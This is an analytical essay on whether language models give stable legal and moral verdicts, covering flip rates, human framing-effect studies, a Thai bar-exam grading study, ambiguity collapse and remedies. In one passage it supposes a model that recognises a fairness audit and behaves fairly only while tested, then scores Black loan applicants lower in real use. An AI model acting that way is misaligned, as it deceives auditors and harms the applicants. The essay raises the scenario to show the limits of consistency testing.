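When a model changes its verdict after an irrelevant edit, what went wrong depends on whether the case has one right answer, several or none.

If a question has one right answer, such as whether the signature on a will is forged, at least one of the conflicting verdicts is wrong, as in the bail example.

Suppose the law allows either community service or a short jail term for a minor theft, and both would be reasonable. Either sentence is lawful, but a model that switches between them when the order of the facts changes is at fault for choosing on an arbitrary basis. An open lottery would be arbitrary too, but it would give every defendant the same chance, whereas a lawyer who knows that a model favors whatever it reads last can arrange the file to influence the sentence.

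Some philosophers think that moral questions have no right answers, only attitudes. On that view, a model's verdict on a dilemma can't be mistaken, but it can mislead a reader who takes it for the model's settled stance. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, similarly argue that people whose judgments change arbitrarily seem to lack underlying values that guide them. One failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks such values. The models in Huang's experiments often failed yes-or-no questions, yet their ratings revealed fairly stable views.

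People's verdicts can also depend on the answer format. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. Participants rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few when they judged each act separately, but they reversed that order when they compared the two side by side. They may have had no fixed ranking of the acts before the researchers asked.

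A test can't show which of these diagnoses is right. People will see a reversal on the trolley problem as an error or as an unformed opinion depending on whether they think the problem has one right answer.

### What a flip rate implies about errors

If every case has one right answer and there are two possible verdicts, the flip rate sets limits on the error rate. A pair of verdicts that differ contains exactly one error, and a pair that match contains either none or two. So if the flip rate is f, the share of wrong verdicts e satisfies

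f/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − f/2.

A flip rate of 20% means that at least 10% of the verdicts are wrong, but as many as 90% could be. The lower limit holds even if noise caused the flips, because random errors still count as errors. A flip rate of zero is compatible with any error rate.

### Whether framing effects discredit human moral judgment

Philosophers have argued for years about what framing effects imply for people's moral judgments. Moral intuitionists believe that some of these judgments are justified without supporting argument. In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) objected that wording and order affect moral judgments in many circumstances. He argued that judgments formed in those circumstances are unreliable and so need independent support.

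Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that reliability depends on how often a frame changes the judgment. In one experiment she discusses, Nick lies to Kathy about a likely defect in the car he is selling her. Participants judged the lie twice, once with Nick and Kathy as strangers and once as friends. The lie was judged worse between friends by 88% of participants when the strangers version came first and by 66% when the friends version came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22% of people would have judged differently in the other order and 78% would not.

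Across the significant effects she collected, an average of about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a belief to be justified, and the roughly 20% of judgments that would have changed is far below that. She also expects everyday judgments to be steadier than judgments about strange dilemmas.

Sinnott-Armstrong and his coauthors answered in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) that a difference between two groups does not measure the chance that a random person's judgment depends on the frame. One reason is that the 22 points are a net change, and some people may have switched in the opposite direction. In the car experiment, 88 people in 100 judged the lie worse between friends when the strangers came first, and 66 in 100 did in the other order. If the 12 who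 did not judge it worse in the first order would all have done so in the second, then 34 of the 88 must have switched the other way. The share whose judgment depended on the order could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 46%.

Testing the same people under both frames avoids this problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did so and concluded that the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments was now stronger. But some of the changes between frames would have happened anyway, because people also answer the same question differently at different times. In a 2022 study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. On the footbridge problem, 10% moved from one side of the scale to the other, and on two other dilemmas 16% and 20% did.

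Even if exactly 80% of judgments stay the same when the frame changes, they aren't necessarily 80% reliable, because a stable judgment can be wrong. Demaree-Cotton also considers what happens when several frames act at once. If three independent frames each left 80% of judgments unchanged, only about 51% would stay the same under all three. She points out that nobody had tested whether frames combine like this. A tester can check this with a language model by making each edit separately and then all of them together.

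McDonald and colleagues argue that the acceptable amount of instability depends on the stakes. They combined 109 articles on positive and negative wording and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations between groups, or 0.22 after correcting for unpublished studies. At 0.22, a randomly chosen person from one group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. An effect of this size might be tolerable in casual advice but not in a murder trial.

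Expertise doesn't seem to make people's judgments more consistent. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In disaster scenarios modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%.

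The order of the cases also affected participants' ratings. Participants rated diverting a trolley with a switch and either pushing or dropping a person into its path. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally bad when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. The researchers also told half of all participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the effects did not shrink.

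A failed test therefore doesn't show that a model is a worse judge than the person who would otherwise decide.

### How a poor judge can pass

A judge who adds a year to every immigrant's sentence can pass many consistency tests. Rewording the case file won't change the sentence, and a more serious crime will still lead to a longer one. Only a test that changes the defendant's nationality can reveal the prejudice, and a tester who doesn't suspect it may not run that test. If the judge's sentences also vary at random, that variation may hide the prejudice even from this test, as it probably did for some models in JudiFair.

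A model can give consistent verdicts by following a crude rule. The crudest is to convict everybody, which a test can expose by changing facts that should alter the verdict. Other crude rules are harder to detect. Fluri and colleagues caution that the simple rules GPT-3.5-turbo probably applied to bail decisions were not necessarily legally correct.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, from models grading essays for a mock Thai bar exam. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks to answers with the right conclusion, even when it described their reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its comments. Such a grader would pass any test that reworded the essay but kept the conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, to the 15 answers at the center of the study. When a model uses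 so few scores, an edit can influence it without changing the score it gives.

A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose a bank's auditors show a model two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The model recognizes this as a fairness test and scores them equally, but gives lower scores to Black applicants when real applications arrive one at a time. The hiring audit found that models can recognize such obvious tests, but it did not find that they change their decisions as a result.

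Developers can also improve a model's score on one test without making it more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't. In 10.9% of pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. When the researchers told the model to work out the opposite question and answer both together, that share fell to 2.9%. But the share of questions where the model gave very different answers to paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise was only about five questions out of 104 and may be chance, but there was no sign that the improvement extended beyond the first test.

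A pass is stronger evidence of good judgment when more poor judges would fail the test. Suppose half of all candidate models are good judges, and 95% of the good ones pass. If 80% of the poor ones also pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is good from 50% to only 54%. If only 20% of the poor ones pass, it raises the chance to 83%. Combining relevant and irrelevant edits, or hiding the test's purpose, makes a pass stronger evidence because fewer poor judges can pass.

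### When agreement hides a reasonable disagreement

In the Thai study, 26 language models and three examiners trained by the country's Bar Council graded the same 15 answers. All had the question, a reference answer and the official grading rules. The examiners and models mostly agreed on 12 answers. In the other three, the students had reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but hadn't cited the legal provision that decided the question.

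Under the rules, a right conclusion earns 0 or 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". The rules don't specify which description fits an answer that omits the decisive provision, so examiners can follow them and still disagree. One examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2. The other two thought the students had explained the substance without naming the provision, and gave scores from 6 to 8.

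On these three answers, 22 of the 26 models averaged at least 5 points, in or near the majority's range. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, with scores of 0.5, 1 and 5.5. The pattern held across companies, prices and model sizes. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost exactly the same scores when the researchers ran it again, so it would have passed a repetition test.

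Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the three examiners. Most of this gap came from the three disputed answers. Without them, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners, so the original figures alone do not show that the models were better graders.

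The study is too small to show how much disagreement the models missed. The evidence for the split comes from three answers to one question and from one strict examiner. If a third of all Thai examiners share that examiner's view, about nine of the 26 models should have taken it too, but if only 5% do, about one should have. "Near the majority" also overstates how close some models were. Only 16 of the 26 averaged between 6 and 8, and the three leading models mostly called the reasoning "acceptable", a compromise that no examiner had chosen for the answer the researchers analyzed in detail.

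The researchers' warning about choosing a model is still sound. A developer who picks the model that agrees best with the average examiner will tend to reject any model that matches a minority of examiners. The chosen model will then look reliable, but it will never give students the low marks they would have received from a strict examiner.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this kind of problem "ambiguity collapse". It occurs when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide. They accept that people and institutions also settle on meanings, and that a model often has to choose one to be useful. But one model may answer the same question for millions of users, many of whom treat its answer as final. A court that interprets a word, by contrast, gives reasons, and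 the losing side can appeal.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply their argument to the trampoline case, in which Judge Newsom asked chatbots whether installing the trampoline was "landscaping". Critics have mostly asked whether a chatbot can find the word's ordinary meaning, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether it has only one, since "landscaping" could mean making land attractive, maintaining plants or reshaping the ground. The court still has to rule for one side. Their objection is strongest if the chatbot's answer leads a judge to overlook the choice between meanings, and weaker if the judge compares the meanings and explains the choice.

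The same dispute arises over how to respond when models contradict one another. In an experiment that Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss, several models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses in training, and in 85% of scenarios they disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit. The experimenters proposed rewriting the principles or restricting how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the disagreement reflects a real choice between moral positions, and that unanimous models would only have hidden that choice. The 85% figure doesn't show which view is right, because models can also disagree by mistake. Someone has to check whether each of the models' conflicting readings fits the text, as both readings did in the Thai exam.

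### Remedies for unstable verdicts

The simplest remedy is to ask the model many times, in several wordings, and take the majority verdict. This removes most random variation, but it strengthens any lean the model already has. The majority of 101 independent runs will be right about 98% of the time if the model is right in 60% of runs on a case, but only about 2% of the time if it is right in 40%.

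In a close case, a majority vote can also make a near tie look like a firm view. A model that convicts in 52% of single runs will convict in about 90% of majority votes over 1,001 runs. Defendants in identical cases will then usually get the same verdict, which is an improvement, but a court that sees only the result won't know how close the case was. The choice of wordings can also decide such a case, so some of the arbitrariness now comes from whoever chose them.

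A tester can balance the order of options or facts in two ways. The first is to ask about each case in every order and combine the answers, which keeps order from favoring one side, at least when its effects are equal and opposite. The second is to give each case one random order. The effect then cancels out across many cases, but order still decides some individual ones. Random order is therefore suitable for an audit of average bias, but it leaves some defendants' verdicts to chance, even if the chance is fair.

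Reporting the spread conceals the least because, as Arbel and Hoffman point out, it shows a judge when to be skeptical. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest also showing the competing readings side by side, with a short reason for each. This is more useful than a percentage because a judge can evaluate a reason. But the spread covers only the readings that models produce. In the Thai exam, a report on the leading models' scores would have left out the strict reading.

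The remaining option is to send unstable cases to a person. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system for moderating online content in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. They can decide the case and fix any unclear rule that made the verdicts differ. The Bar Council could similarly clarify its rule by stating how many points to deduct for a missing provision.

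Sending a case to a person when the model's answers vary helps only with unstable judgments. If the model is consistently prejudiced or consistently misreads a case, no person reviews it. The reviewer may also be inconsistent, and the philosophers' results suggest that asking reviewers to imagine other descriptions of the case won't prevent framing effects. A safer procedure is to give two people different versions of the case, without showing them the model's verdict, and compare their decisions. If they disagree, they can discuss the case and give written reasons for the outcome, which the losing side can then challenge.
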